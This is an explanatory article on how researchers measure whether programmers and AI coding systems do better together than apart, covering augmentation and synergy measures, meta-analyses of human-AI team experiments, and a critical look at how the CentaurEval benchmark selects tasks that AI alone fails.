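# Measuring whether people and AI code better together: collaboration benchmarks, levels of human intervention and cognitive load

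## What it means for a human-AI team to outperform either party alone

Programmers now do much of their work with AI systems. Some use a code assistant, which suggests code or answers questions while the programmer makes the changes. Others hand whole jobs to a coding agent, which plans, edits files, runs code and revises its work without step-by-step direction. A person and an AI system working on the same task form a human-AI team. Researchers who study these teams want to know whether the team does better than the person would alone, and whether it does better than the AI would alone. The two answers often differ, and few experiments measure both.

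### What an ordinary coding benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI systems on equal terms. A coding task consists of a written description and often some existing code. In HumanEval, an early benchmark from 2021, the AI writes a single function. In SWE-Bench, from 2023, it repairs a real software project. The benchmark then runs the AI's program against tests that are kept hidden so that the AI cannot write code just to pass them. An attempt succeeds only if the program passes every test. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so an AI that succeeds on 130 of 200 attempts has a pass rate of 65%.

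HumanEval, SWE-Bench and similar benchmarks test the AI alone, so their pass rates don't measure how a person would help or hinder it. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, a coding benchmark for teams, point out that these benchmarks also supply complete requirements at the start. They therefore skip the stage at which a developer works out what the client wants, where a person might contribute a good deal. The AI with the highest pass rate is also not always the best partner. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite work by Gagan Bansal and others that maximising an AI's accuracy on its own can make the team less useful, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave.

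### Augmentation and synergy

Write E[person], E[AI] and E[team] for the expected score of each, meaning the average over many attempts and, where people take part, over many people. Two differences then matter:

- Augmentation = E[team] − E[person]
- Synergy = E[team] − max(E[person], E[AI])

max(E[person], E[AI]) is the larger of the two solo scores. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use the same two comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They call the result human augmentation when the team outperforms the person alone, and synergy only when it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

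Synergy can never be larger than augmentation, because its baseline, the better of the two solo scores, is at least as high as the person's solo score. Synergy and augmentation are equal when the person scores higher alone than the AI does. Because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, synergy cannot exceed 100% minus the better solo score, so a team has almost no room to show synergy when the AI alone already solves nearly every task.

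Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems have synergy in mind, where the team outperforms both the human and the AI working alone, since otherwise one could just use the better of the two. Augmentation, where the team outperforms the human alone, is the more useful measure when law, ethics or safety prevents leaving the job to the AI. For example, a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge wants to know how much the AI helps the doctor.

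### An invented example with ten tasks

Suppose a programmer and an AI each attempt the same ten tasks alone. The programmer passes tasks 1 to 4, the AI passes tasks 3 to 8, and neither passes 9 or 10. Two teams, each pairing the same AI with an equally able programmer, then attempt the same tasks.

| | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1–4 | 40% | | |
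| AI alone | 3–8 | 60% | | |
| Team A | 1–5 | 50% | +10 points | −10 points |
| Team B | 1–7 | 70% | +30 points | +10 points |
| Right partner chosen on every task | 1–8 | 80% | +40 points | +20 points |

The programmer in Team A accepts the AI's program for task 5 but rejects its correct programs for tasks 6, 7 and 8. The AI has helped, but it would have done better alone. Team B rejects a correct program only on task 8, and scores higher than either the programmer or the AI working alone.

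Team B still falls short of 80%, the score of someone who always knew which partner to trust. That ceiling depends on which tasks each party fails, as well as how many. Had the programmer passed tasks 3 to 6 instead of 1 to 4, the solo scores would still be 40% and 60%, but the ceiling would drop to 60%, the AI's own score, because the AI also passed all four of those tasks.

To score above 80%, a team has to solve task 9 or task 10, which it cannot do by choosing between two finished programs. Instead, the programmer might work out what an ambiguous requirement means, for instance, and the AI might then write the code. CentaurEval's tasks are meant to call for roughly this kind of work, being nearly unsolvable for the AI alone and inefficient for the person alone. The synergy figure does not show whether a team worked this way or just chose between finished programs. A team that passed tasks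 3 to 9 would score 70%, the same as Team B, even though it solved task 9, which neither party could solve alone.

The best accuracy a human-AI team could reach can be well above that of its better member. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) collected answers from people and from the model GPT-5-mini to questions about facts, long documents and deception. On 952 test questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the AI's answer 68.9%. A rule that chose between the two according to their confidence reached 69.3%, a synergy of 0.4 percentage points. Choosing perfectly would have reached 77.8%, because the people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The rule achieved little of this possible gain because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. The study also excluded one set of factual questions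 because the AI scored 98.3% on it, which left little room for improvement.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that once the errors of a person and an AI are correlated beyond a critical level, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. The proof covers only such rules, so it does not apply to a programmer and an agent who build a program together through back-and-forth.

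Averages over people can mislead in another way. Suppose a weak programmer passes three of ten tasks alone, a strong one passes nine, and an AI passes six. The people's average is six, the same as the AI's. When both can use the AI, the weak programmer copies it and passes six, while the strong one ignores it and still passes nine. The team average is now 7.5, a synergy of 15 percentage points, though neither programmer has beaten both their own solo score and the AI's. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a study of stock-ordering decisions, describes this as a selection effect and defines a stricter measure for individuals, which is a person's score with the AI minus the higher of their solo score and the AI's. Each person played a given game under only one condition, so the researchers could not compute this measure for any individual. They could estimate a lower bound on the share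 of participants who gained by this measure, which was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game.

### Why an experiment needs three arms

To measure synergy, an experiment must compare three conditions: the person alone, the AI alone and the team, all with the same tasks and scoring. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong that included all three. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%.

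A study that doesn't test the AI alone can measure only augmentation, the team's gain over people working alone. On the hotel reviews, the team scored 14 points above people alone but 4 points below the AI alone. On the birds, it scored 9 points above people alone, who were the better solo performers. Without the AI-alone scores, the reviews would look like the better use of a team. This score is usually missing. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a continually updated pooling of experiments, gathered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, and only 171 of those effects came with a score for the AI alone.

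Other studies lack a human-only baseline. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork and let human experts comment on failed attempts. With this feedback, the share of jobs that the model Claude Sonnet 4 completed rose from 39.8% to 51.2%. That is a gain over the AI alone, but the study did not measure how many of the same jobs the experts would have completed by themselves. If they would have completed 90%, the arrangement would be a poor use of their skills, though it might still cost less.

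An experiment that tests people and an AI only separately can show which performs better alone, but not how well they would perform together. Cabrera's AI scored 73% on both tasks, but the human-AI team scored below that on one and far above it on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, which would explain the pattern.

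### Intervention, load and who is compared with whom

Researchers testing a human-AI team must choose the level of intervention, which is how much a person may do during the AI's work, from nothing to free collaboration. This choice can change the result considerably. In the inventory study, some participants saw the AI's recommendation and then placed the order themselves, while others could only send the AI written guidance every four rounds. Both groups worked with the same AI, but the participants who placed the orders did clearly better. CentaurEval compares four levels of intervention.

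Pass rates also don't measure how demanding the work is for the person. Cognitive load is a task's demand on a person's limited working memory and attention. Two programmers may pass the same tasks with an AI, but one may be at ease while the other is worn out from checking the AI's code. Researchers often measure load with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's workload on six scales afterward. Some try to measure it during the work, using brain signals or reaction times.

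In a within-subject design, each participant works under every condition, so researchers can compare each person's results with and without the AI. Suppose one programmer passes two tasks alone and four with an AI, while another passes seven alone and nine with an AI. Each has gained two tasks, and the comparison shows this directly despite their difference in skill. If different people worked under each condition, one group could by chance include more strong programmers, which could hide a real gain or create the appearance of one. However, participants in a within-subject design learn and tire as they go, and they cannot attempt the same task afresh. Researchers therefore give them different tasks of similar difficulty and vary the order of the conditions.

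### The case for evaluating teams

All this takes more work than running a model on stored tasks, and most popular AI benchmarks still involve no people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve tasks jointly. They reason that benchmarks direct research, so testing AI alone encourages systems that replace people. Their project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, adds that strong models soon reach the top of exam-style tests, and the scores then no longer distinguish between them. Tests without people also don't measure how well an AI works with a user who asks follow-up questions or needs to check the output.

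Haupt and Brynjolfsson write the team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computing and L is the minutes of human time. The three arms are f(0, L) for the person alone, f(K, 0) for the AI alone and f(K, L) for the team. Unlike a synergy score, the formula accounts for how much computing and human time are used. The derivative ∂f/∂L is the improvement from one more minute of a person's time. In the invented example, Team B passed one more task than the AI alone. If that extra task took a programmer all day, an employer might sensibly use the AI alone.

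Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but focus more on how the AI behaves as a partner. They argue that current benchmarks mostly reward confident answers, which gives developers little reason to build systems that ask clarifying questions, express uncertainty or help the user learn. As a precedent, they cite safety tests of whether an AI could help someone design a biological weapon. These are in effect tests of a team, because testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge, a Science article of August 2026 also recommends evaluation by partnership, with attention to overreliance and the loss of skills over the long term.

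The argument about measurement is stronger than the forecast that team benchmarks would redirect AI development. The hotel review and bird examples already show that solo scores do not predict a team's score. Kulveit and colleagues base the forecast on economic theory and the influence of past benchmarks, but they have not tested whether team benchmarks would have this effect.

They take the practical objections seriously. The most obvious is that recruiting people, getting ethics approval and measuring their work is far slower and more expensive than running an automated test. Their most convincing reply is to use human studies sparingly. Developers would run solo benchmarks on every model, use simulated partners while refining a design, and bring in real participants only for systems close to release or to set a baseline in a new field. Shared platforms and crowdsourced participants would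 spread the expense further.

The simulated partners are the weak point in this plan. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect current simulations to underrepresent fatigue, bias and the diversity of real users. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the value of such simulations depends on how well they approximate the population being studied. Checking that requires an experiment with people, which brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

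Another objection is that people vary in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes team scores noisy. The standard remedies are within-subject designs, large enough samples and clear reporting of who took part. These work well against noise within one study but help less with comparisons between studies, because a team score depends on the particular people as well as the AI, and a gain among experts may not appear among students. Kulveit and colleagues consider skill at working with AI an especially important confounder and suggest that researchers start by learning to measure it.

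Variation also makes results hard to reproduce. Researchers can rerun a stored benchmark on the same model, but they can't repeat a team study with the same people in the same state, because the participants have learned from the first round. Standard protocols let researchers repeat the study with new participants, but as in medicine and psychology, the repeat can confirm only an average with a margin of error.

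Kulveit and colleagues recommend software engineering for a first trial, where success is fairly objective and there are already many developers. They would take real issues from open-source projects and compare four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI working asynchronously, as when the AI drafts and the person edits later. They would record the issues resolved, the quality of the code, the time taken and how often participants were right to accept or overrule the AI. They would also test participants, unaided, on new problems before and after the session. These initial measures don't include cognitive load, although the paper lists it among the outcomes worth measuring.

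## How often teams beat the better of person and AI

Single experiments can give opposite results, as Cabrera's did with hotel reviews and bird pictures. Researchers use a meta-analysis to average the results of many experiments and check which features of the experiments go with better or worse results. Vaccaro and colleagues published one in 2024, with 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them on AI that classifies or predicts. Their second, AutoAnalysis, covers generative AI, and its release of 26 October 2026 contains about five times as many results. In both, teams on average did better than people working alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI.

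### Hedges' g and the two averages

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and the quality of a text. To average them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference into an effect size called Hedges' g, which counts the difference in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how far individual scores typically lie from their average. The formula is:

g = J × (average team score − average baseline score) / standard deviation

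The standard deviation is pooled across both groups, and J, a factor just below 1, corrects a slight overestimate in small samples. Augmentation uses the person's solo score as the baseline, while synergy uses the better of the person's and the AI's solo scores.

Suppose programmers pass 50% of tasks on average without an AI and 60% with one, and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points. The gain is half a standard deviation, so g is about 0.5. If the programmers were more alike, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same gain would give a g of about 1, so readers can't convert g into a gain in pass rate without knowing how much the participants varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means that the team did worse than the baseline.

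| | 2024 review | AutoAnalysis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), 370 effects | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), 1,955 effects |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), 370 effects | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), 171 effects |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how precise each average is. If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.64 means the average person with an AI outscored about 74% of people without one, and 0.53 means they outscored about 70%.

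The intervals of the two reviews overlap on both measures, so the data don't show whether generative AI made teams better or worse. In the 2024 review, average synergy was −0.56 in studies published in 2020 and 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, which suggested progress. The later figure of −0.35 gives no sign that this progress continued.

The newer synergy figure is based on so few effects because the two reviews had different inclusion rules. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues accepted an experiment only if it measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Their AutoAnalysis also accepted experiments without an AI-alone score, so its augmentation figure draws on 451 experiments and its synergy figure on 54. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those 54 may differ systematically from the rest. A few of them also pull the average down. Without the eight most unusual experiments,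 synergy is −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

Chance also biases measured synergy slightly downward. The baseline is the higher of the two solo scores, and when the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher score is often the one that luck has raised. This bias is probably small when one is much better than the other.

### How much the results vary

The results vary widely around both averages. A common measure of this variation, or heterogeneity, is I², the share of the variation between results that does not come from sampling error (the chance involved in testing a limited number of people). In AutoAnalysis, I² is 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy, so nearly all the variation reflects real differences between the experiments in their tasks, participants, AI systems and ways of working.

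I² is a share, so it does not show how widely the effects are spread. The 2024 review gives the variance of the true synergy effects as 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If those effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, 95% of them lie between roughly −2.4 and 1.9, and about four in ten are above zero. Similarly, the team beat the better solo performer in 140 (44%) of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, though some of those wins will be due to chance.

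Teams lose to the better of person and AI somewhat more often than they beat it, but they still win in many cases. These averages suggest that a software company shouldn't assume synergy and should test the AI alone before paying people to work alongside it, but they don't show that the company's own programmers would make the AI's results worse.

### What goes with better results

Features that might account for the variation are called moderators. The 2024 review gives these averages for the four that matter most here:

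| Group of effects | Number | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Labour divided in advance | 4 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Labour not divided in advance | 366 | 0.64 | −0.24 |
| AI explains its output | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI does not explain | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

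(In the first row the two measures coincide, so 0.40 and 0.46 differ only because of how the statistical model shares information between groups. Analysed separately, these effects give 0.39 for both.)

The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. Teams beat both when the person was stronger, but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, so a weaker person could overrule a better AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) offers a further reason, deriving mathematically that synergy depends on either party being able to spot and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, it also found what it calls a "dominance trap", in which people lose the habit of correcting an AI that is much better than they are.

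AutoAnalysis also shows larger augmentation when the AI is stronger, partly because a person has more to gain by copying a better partner. For coding, this suggests that as agents improve, studies without an AI-alone condition may report growing benefits even while synergy shrinks.

The 2024 review found better results for creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended, than for decision tasks, in which they choose an option or give a number. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. However, the average for creation tasks rests on 34 effects, and its confidence interval includes zero. People also seem to have been better than the AI at these tasks, since teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 standard deviations but people alone by only 0.52. The better results may therefore reflect the people's strength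 rather than the type of task. In the newer experiments, people and AI perform about equally well on creation tasks. If creation tasks do favor teams, that is encouraging for programmers who help write the code, but a programmer who only accepts or rejects an agent's finished code is making a decision.

Division of labour means researchers assign different parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. Only three experiments in the 2024 review did this. In one, an AI classified the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed the rest to a person. The team was right 84% of the time, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI. In another, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients, and accuracy reached 93%, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI. In the third, which is closest to everyday coding with an assistant,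 an AI drafted summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, against 5.8 for those people wrote themselves. In AutoAnalysis, divided labour is associated with higher synergy (p = 0.031, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many moderators without correcting for their number, so one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

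Explanations from the AI made no clear difference in the 2024 data but were associated with greater augmentation in AutoAnalysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 data and propose that explanations help when people can find out whether the AI was right. Synergy averaged 0.30 when participants received explanations and saw the correct answer after each case, but −0.31 when they received explanations alone. The 0.30 average comes from only 24 effects and is compatible with zero. Still, the idea suits programming, where running tests quickly shows whether the AI's code works.

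None of these moderators is an established cause. The experiments differed in task, participants and AI all at once, so a study with divided labour may also have had a better interface or more skilled people. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the moderators one at a time, so their analysis can't separate the moderators' effects. Testing whether divided labour produces synergy would require randomly assigning teams to work with or without it on the same tasks. For feedback, only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 review showed participants the correct answers, and none varied this experimentally.

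### A review carried out by AI agents

Vaccaro and colleagues did the 2024 review largely by hand. For AutoAnalysis, they set the rules in advance and left most of the work to AI agents, which repeat it on a schedule so that new studies enter the averages. They started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent follows citations to and from each accepted paper, which brought the total to 15,495. GPT-6.1 Sol screened titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 records. GPT-6 Astra then looked for a readable copy of each paper, judged the full text, accepted 420 papers and extracted their numbers.

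The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), and they call this a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study. They give agreement rates only for a second audit, in which an agent running on Claude Fable 5.1 also reviewed 30 papers per stage. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

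Finding no errors in thirty papers is reassuring, but it would not be surprising even if one paper in twenty contained a mistake. Wrongly rejected papers are even harder to catch. If 1% of the roughly 13,000 records the screening agent rejected were suitable, about 130 papers would be missing, and a sample of 30 rejected records would usually contain none of them. The best support for the main result is that the 2024 review reached a similar one from an almost entirely different set of studies. The moderator findings lack that support because the two reviews only partly agree on them.

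AutoAnalysis also leaves out preprints, working papers and technical reports. Peer review filters out some weak studies, but it takes time, so peer-reviewed experiments tend to involve older models. It can also favour positive results. Smaller experiments in AutoAnalysis reported larger augmentation, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, although a standard test for missing studies found none.

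### The evidence on programming

Neither review gives a separate average for programming. AutoAnalysis reports only combined results, although its agents record each study's subject area and two of the twelve earlier reviews they started from are about AI tools for programmers.

One effect in the 2024 review comes from a coding experiment that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) asked 32 software engineers at IBM to translate code from Java to Python. Each engineer worked for 30 minutes without AI and 30 minutes with one or five translations by TransCoder, an early code model. The engineers made 0.63 errors per line of code without AI and 0.31 with it, a difference of about one standard deviation. The AI's own translations averaged 0.37 errors per line.

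Because the AI translations varied in quality, Weisz and colleagues compared each engineer's code with the translations that engineer had received. Seventeen of the 32 engineers produced fewer errors per line than their best AI translation, while nine produced more than their worst. The group as a whole made a small but statistically significant improvement. However, it made no net improvement over the AI in the share of methods (self-contained pieces of the program) that passed their tests. The experiment therefore shows synergy when scored by errors, but not when scored by something close to a pass rate. Many of the engineers who did worse never ran their code, although running it would have exposed many of the mistakes.

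TransCoder is far behind current models, so its error rates are weak evidence about coding with AI today. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies comparing programming with and without generative AI, so the gains it reports are augmentation. Most of the studies measured the time taken or the number of code changes submitted. The average gain was 0.33, but it depended heavily on the setting: 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

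The list of studies by Maier and colleagues also shows how a ban on preprints can bias the evidence. When they compiled it, six of the seven laboratory studies had passed peer review, but none of the seven studies in companies and open-source projects had. A rule like the one in AutoAnalysis would have kept almost all the experiments with large gains and removed every study of real software work. The 2024 review has a similar bias, since all 370 of its effects come from laboratory or online experiments, according to Berger and colleagues.

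The 2024 review also excludes tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone but can do with the other's help. CentaurEval's tasks nearly fit that description, so its positive result for teams doesn't contradict the review's negative average.

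## How CentaurEval builds coding tasks that need both a person and an AI

CentaurEval uses collaboration-necessary tasks, which are designed to need both the person and the AI. The experiments in those reviews mostly measured whether a team did ordinary tasks better. Luo, Ni and colleagues first described the method in *HAI-Eval* (November 2025), partly in response to Haupt and Brynjolfsson's call for ways to measure what people contribute. The benchmark was renamed CentaurEval when ICML, a machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026.

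### The definition of necessity

Luo and colleagues define necessity by two conditions on a task T:

- Pr(an AI solves T alone) ≤ θ
- E[team's score on T] − E[person's score on T] ≥ δ

Pr stands for probability and E for the expected score. θ is a ceiling close to zero that applies to every autonomous agent, whichever model it runs on. δ is a positive margin, so the second condition sets a minimum for augmentation.

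Neither condition requires the person to fail. A programmer who passes a task 60% of the time alone and 90% with an AI would meet the second condition for any δ up to 30 points.

Luo and colleagues also want tasks to be hard for the AI because of their context rather than because they require a hard algorithm. A very hard algorithm would probably stop the person too, so working together would not help.

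### Barriers for the AI and burdens for the person

CentaurEval has 45 templates, which are programming problems with some details left open, such as the size of the data and the name of the client's company. The templates cover three professional tracks (software development, machine-learning engineering and data science) and three levels of difficulty, with 15 templates for each track and 15 for each level. The level depends on how complex the algorithm is, how much code the solution needs and how long a qualified expert would take.

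Each template begins with an algorithmic core, a fairly basic problem such as counting or searching. Luo and colleagues then wrap the core in barriers meant to stop an AI:

- **Underspecified requirements.** The description leaves something vague that the solver must work out.
- **Diagrams.** Part of the specification is a drawing of a program's structure or of a database's tables, and the solver has to extract the rules from it.
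- **Legacy code.** The project contains old code with little documentation.
- **Business rules.** The solution must respect constraints that are particular to an industry or company.

The experiment's records include examples of an agent failing at such a barrier. One task required a model "optimized for accuracy" without further definition. The agent chose a default loss function, the formula that a model learns to minimise, and kept it despite poor results instead of questioning whether it had understood the goal. In another task, based on the puzzle game Clickomania, the agent copied a search from the legacy code that was far too slow.

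Luo and colleagues base these barriers on relational complexity theory, a psychological theory that a problem gets harder as a person has to consider more related things at once. The theory is about human thinking, so only a trial with real models could show whether the barriers stop a language model but not a person.

People struggle with these tasks for more ordinary reasons. Some templates need a lot of repetitive code, such as scripts that read data files or set up a program's configuration. Others need algorithms or software interfaces that are useful in industry but seldom taught at university. People have 60 minutes for each task, and speed affects their score. An AI can write the repetitive code in seconds and was probably trained on the unfamiliar algorithms and interfaces, so a sensible programmer would give it those parts.

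### From 45 templates to 450 tasks

An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turns each template into complete tasks, which Luo and colleagues call instances. It uses four tools. One picks the numbers that affect the task's difficulty, using fixed rules and set ranges. Another picks software versions from an approved list. The other two fill in surface details. One of these makes up the company, its industry and the user's role, and the other makes up the names of functions and variables.

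For example, the template for a network-upgrade problem allows 10 to 30 nodes and an upgrade budget of 3 to 10. In the published example, the tool chose 23 nodes, 42 connections and a budget of 7. The agent then writes a realistic scenario around these numbers and adds some ambiguity that the solver must resolve. It also produces a script that tests solutions to that instance.

People receive task instances newly generated from the templates. AI agents attempt a fixed set of 450, ten from each template, so that later researchers can test new models on the same tasks. The solo scores of people and AI therefore come from different instances of the same templates.

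Everyone works in VS Code, a code editor, and the AI runs through GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that supports models from several companies. The solver can see some tests while working, but hidden tests decide the result. A program passes only if it gives correct answers and stays within time and memory limits. The benchmark sets these limits by running one efficient and one inefficient reference solution on the same computer.

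Two experts reviewed the instances, each with at least three years of industry experience or an equivalent academic record. For each template, they first read three instances and tried to solve all three. If all three passed, the agent generated seven more. The experts read all seven but tried to solve only two, chosen at random. If any instance failed, the template was revised and the review started again. The experts read all 450 instances and tried to solve half of them.

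Forty of the 45 templates passed on the first attempt. Three needed a revision, and the experts rejected two, which Luo and colleagues replaced.

### Keeping only the tasks that AI fails

The main safeguard is the screening, in which Luo and colleagues kept a template only if chosen AI models almost always failed on it. The baseline model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that participants later used through Copilot. It attempted 20 instances of each template with no human help. Two further models, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 10 each. A template survived only if:

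- the baseline model's passes ÷ 20 ≤ 0.05
- each further model's passes ÷ 10 ≤ 0.10

Both limits allow a model exactly one success per template. The percentages differ only because the number of attempts does.

The final templates met these limits easily. (The counts below follow from the published percentages.)

| Model | Attempts | Passes | Pass rate | Templates never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
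| Claude Sonnet 4 | 900 | 3 | 0.33% | 42 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 | 0 | 0% | 45 of 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 450 | 1 | 0.22% | 44 of 45 |

For 42 of the templates, none of the three models solved any instance. Gemini's single success must therefore have come on a template that Claude Sonnet 4 also solved once. GPT-4.1 solved no instances, although it had written the task descriptions.

This is a loose test for any one template. An agent that could solve one in ten of a template's instances would still have about a 39% chance of solving no more than one out of 20, which would let the template through. The combined result is much stronger evidence. With only three passes in 900 attempts, there can't be many templates that the baseline model could often solve.

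### An easy task about palindromes

One of the easy tasks for software developers gives the solver a whole number n, up to one billion. The program must count the numbers from 0 to n whose binary form reads the same in both directions. For example, 5 is included because it is 101 in binary.

The obvious program checks every number in turn. When n is one billion, it makes about a billion checks and will probably run out of time.

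A better program builds the palindromes directly. The second half of a palindrome mirrors the first, so the first half determines the whole number. In a palindrome with five binary digits, or bits, the first bit must be 1, because binary numbers don't start with 0. The next two bits can each be 0 or 1, and the last two repeat the first two in reverse. That gives four palindromes: 10001, 10101, 11011 and 11111.

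In general, there are 2^(h−1) palindromes with L bits, where h is half of L, rounded up. Each odd length has as many as the even length that follows it: one each for lengths 1 and 2, two each for lengths 3 and 4, and so on. One billion has 30 bits, so the total for all lengths up to 30 is:

2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁴) = 2 × (2¹⁵ − 1) = 65,534

Including zero brings the total to 65,535. A program can generate all of these in a fraction of a second and count those no larger than n. When n is one billion, the count is 63,284.

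It is hard to believe that this algorithm was too difficult for the leading models of 2025. Luo and colleagues even recommend generating the palindromes directly in their published summary of the task, but the agents did not receive that summary. According to a note above it, the original text is "more verbose to make it hard for LLM parsing" (LLM stands for large language model), and this makes cooperation necessary. The same note accompanies the other two sample tasks.

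If the wording is the real barrier, the person mainly contributes to this task by reading a long-winded description and restating it briefly. Programmers need that skill because clients seldom write tidy specifications, but it is much narrower than the "higher-order reasoning" that Luo and colleagues say current models lack.

The test procedure may also have contributed. The starter code for the palindrome task includes a finished function that checks a single number, which encourages the solver to check every number. An unaided agent's run ends as soon as its program passes the visible tests. If those tests use small numbers, a slow program will pass them, and the run will end with no sign that the program is too slow for the hidden tests. The baseline agent's runs on easy tasks lasted only about two minutes on average, while people had an hour. Its programs passed about 28% of the test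 cases on those tasks, so at least some of them partly worked.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the wording by giving the agents the short summaries instead of the original descriptions and leaving everything else unchanged. If the pass rate rose sharply, the wording would have been the barrier, but if it stayed near zero, the problem would lie in the algorithm, the planning or the tests. Luo and colleagues report no such comparison.

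The hard data-science sample also has a fairly standard core. The program moves a window along a list of transactions. At each step, it finds the x most frequent values in the window and adds up all their occurrences. Recounting the whole window each time is too slow. But each step removes one transaction and adds another, so at most two counts change. A program that keeps the values sorted by frequency can therefore update its total quickly.

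In the medium machine-learning sample, the program must find the longest palindrome that a route through a network can spell without visiting any node twice. Some of the networks have several hundred nodes. If every node carries the same letter, every route spells a palindrome, and the task becomes finding the longest such route. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for all large networks. The test networks are presumably easier than the worst case, since the tests need correct answers to compare with. Still, an agent that fails this task may have failed at the algorithm, which is the kind of difficulty the templates were supposed to avoid.

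### What the screening decides in advance

In the main experiment, the baseline model working alone passed 0.67% of the fixed tasks. Its score was bound to be close to zero, because Luo and colleagues had kept only tasks on which this model almost always failed. They read the score as evidence of a fundamental gap in the reasoning of current models, but it mostly reflects how they selected the tasks.

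The published screening results cover only the final templates, so it is unclear how many drafts the models solved or how much rewriting it took before they failed. The barriers are powerful if the models failed on most first drafts, but if Luo and colleagues had to discard or rewrite nine drafts for every one they kept, the 45 final templates are rare exceptions.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were not used in the screening, provide a more independent test. Neither passed any of the 450 tasks on its first attempt, which suggests that the tasks aren't hard only for the three screening models. However, both are older than the screening models from the same companies, so one would expect them to do worse anyway. A stronger model from outside the screening would have been a harder test. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not include OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 because Copilot's agent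 mode did not support them at the time.

Luo and colleagues also note that the models did almost equally badly at every level of difficulty and in every track. They conclude that the bottleneck is understanding the requirements and making a plan, because failures caused by the algorithms would have become more common as the algorithms got harder. The screening weakens this argument too, because every template, easy or hard, had to have a pass rate below the same ceiling, so the rates had almost no room to differ. The share of individual test cases passed, which the screening did not limit, fell from 28% on easy tasks to 12% on hard ones.

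The agents' logs are better evidence for this view because they show how particular attempts went wrong, as with the loss function. But they don't show how common each kind of failure was.

The screening also affects the team's result. The AI alone scores close to zero, so the person is the better solo performer and synergy equals augmentation. Both are 12.2 percentage points on CentaurEval, where teams passed 31.11% of their tasks and people alone passed 18.89%. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the stronger of the two. The screening therefore made a positive result more likely than it would be on an ordinary selection of programming tasks.

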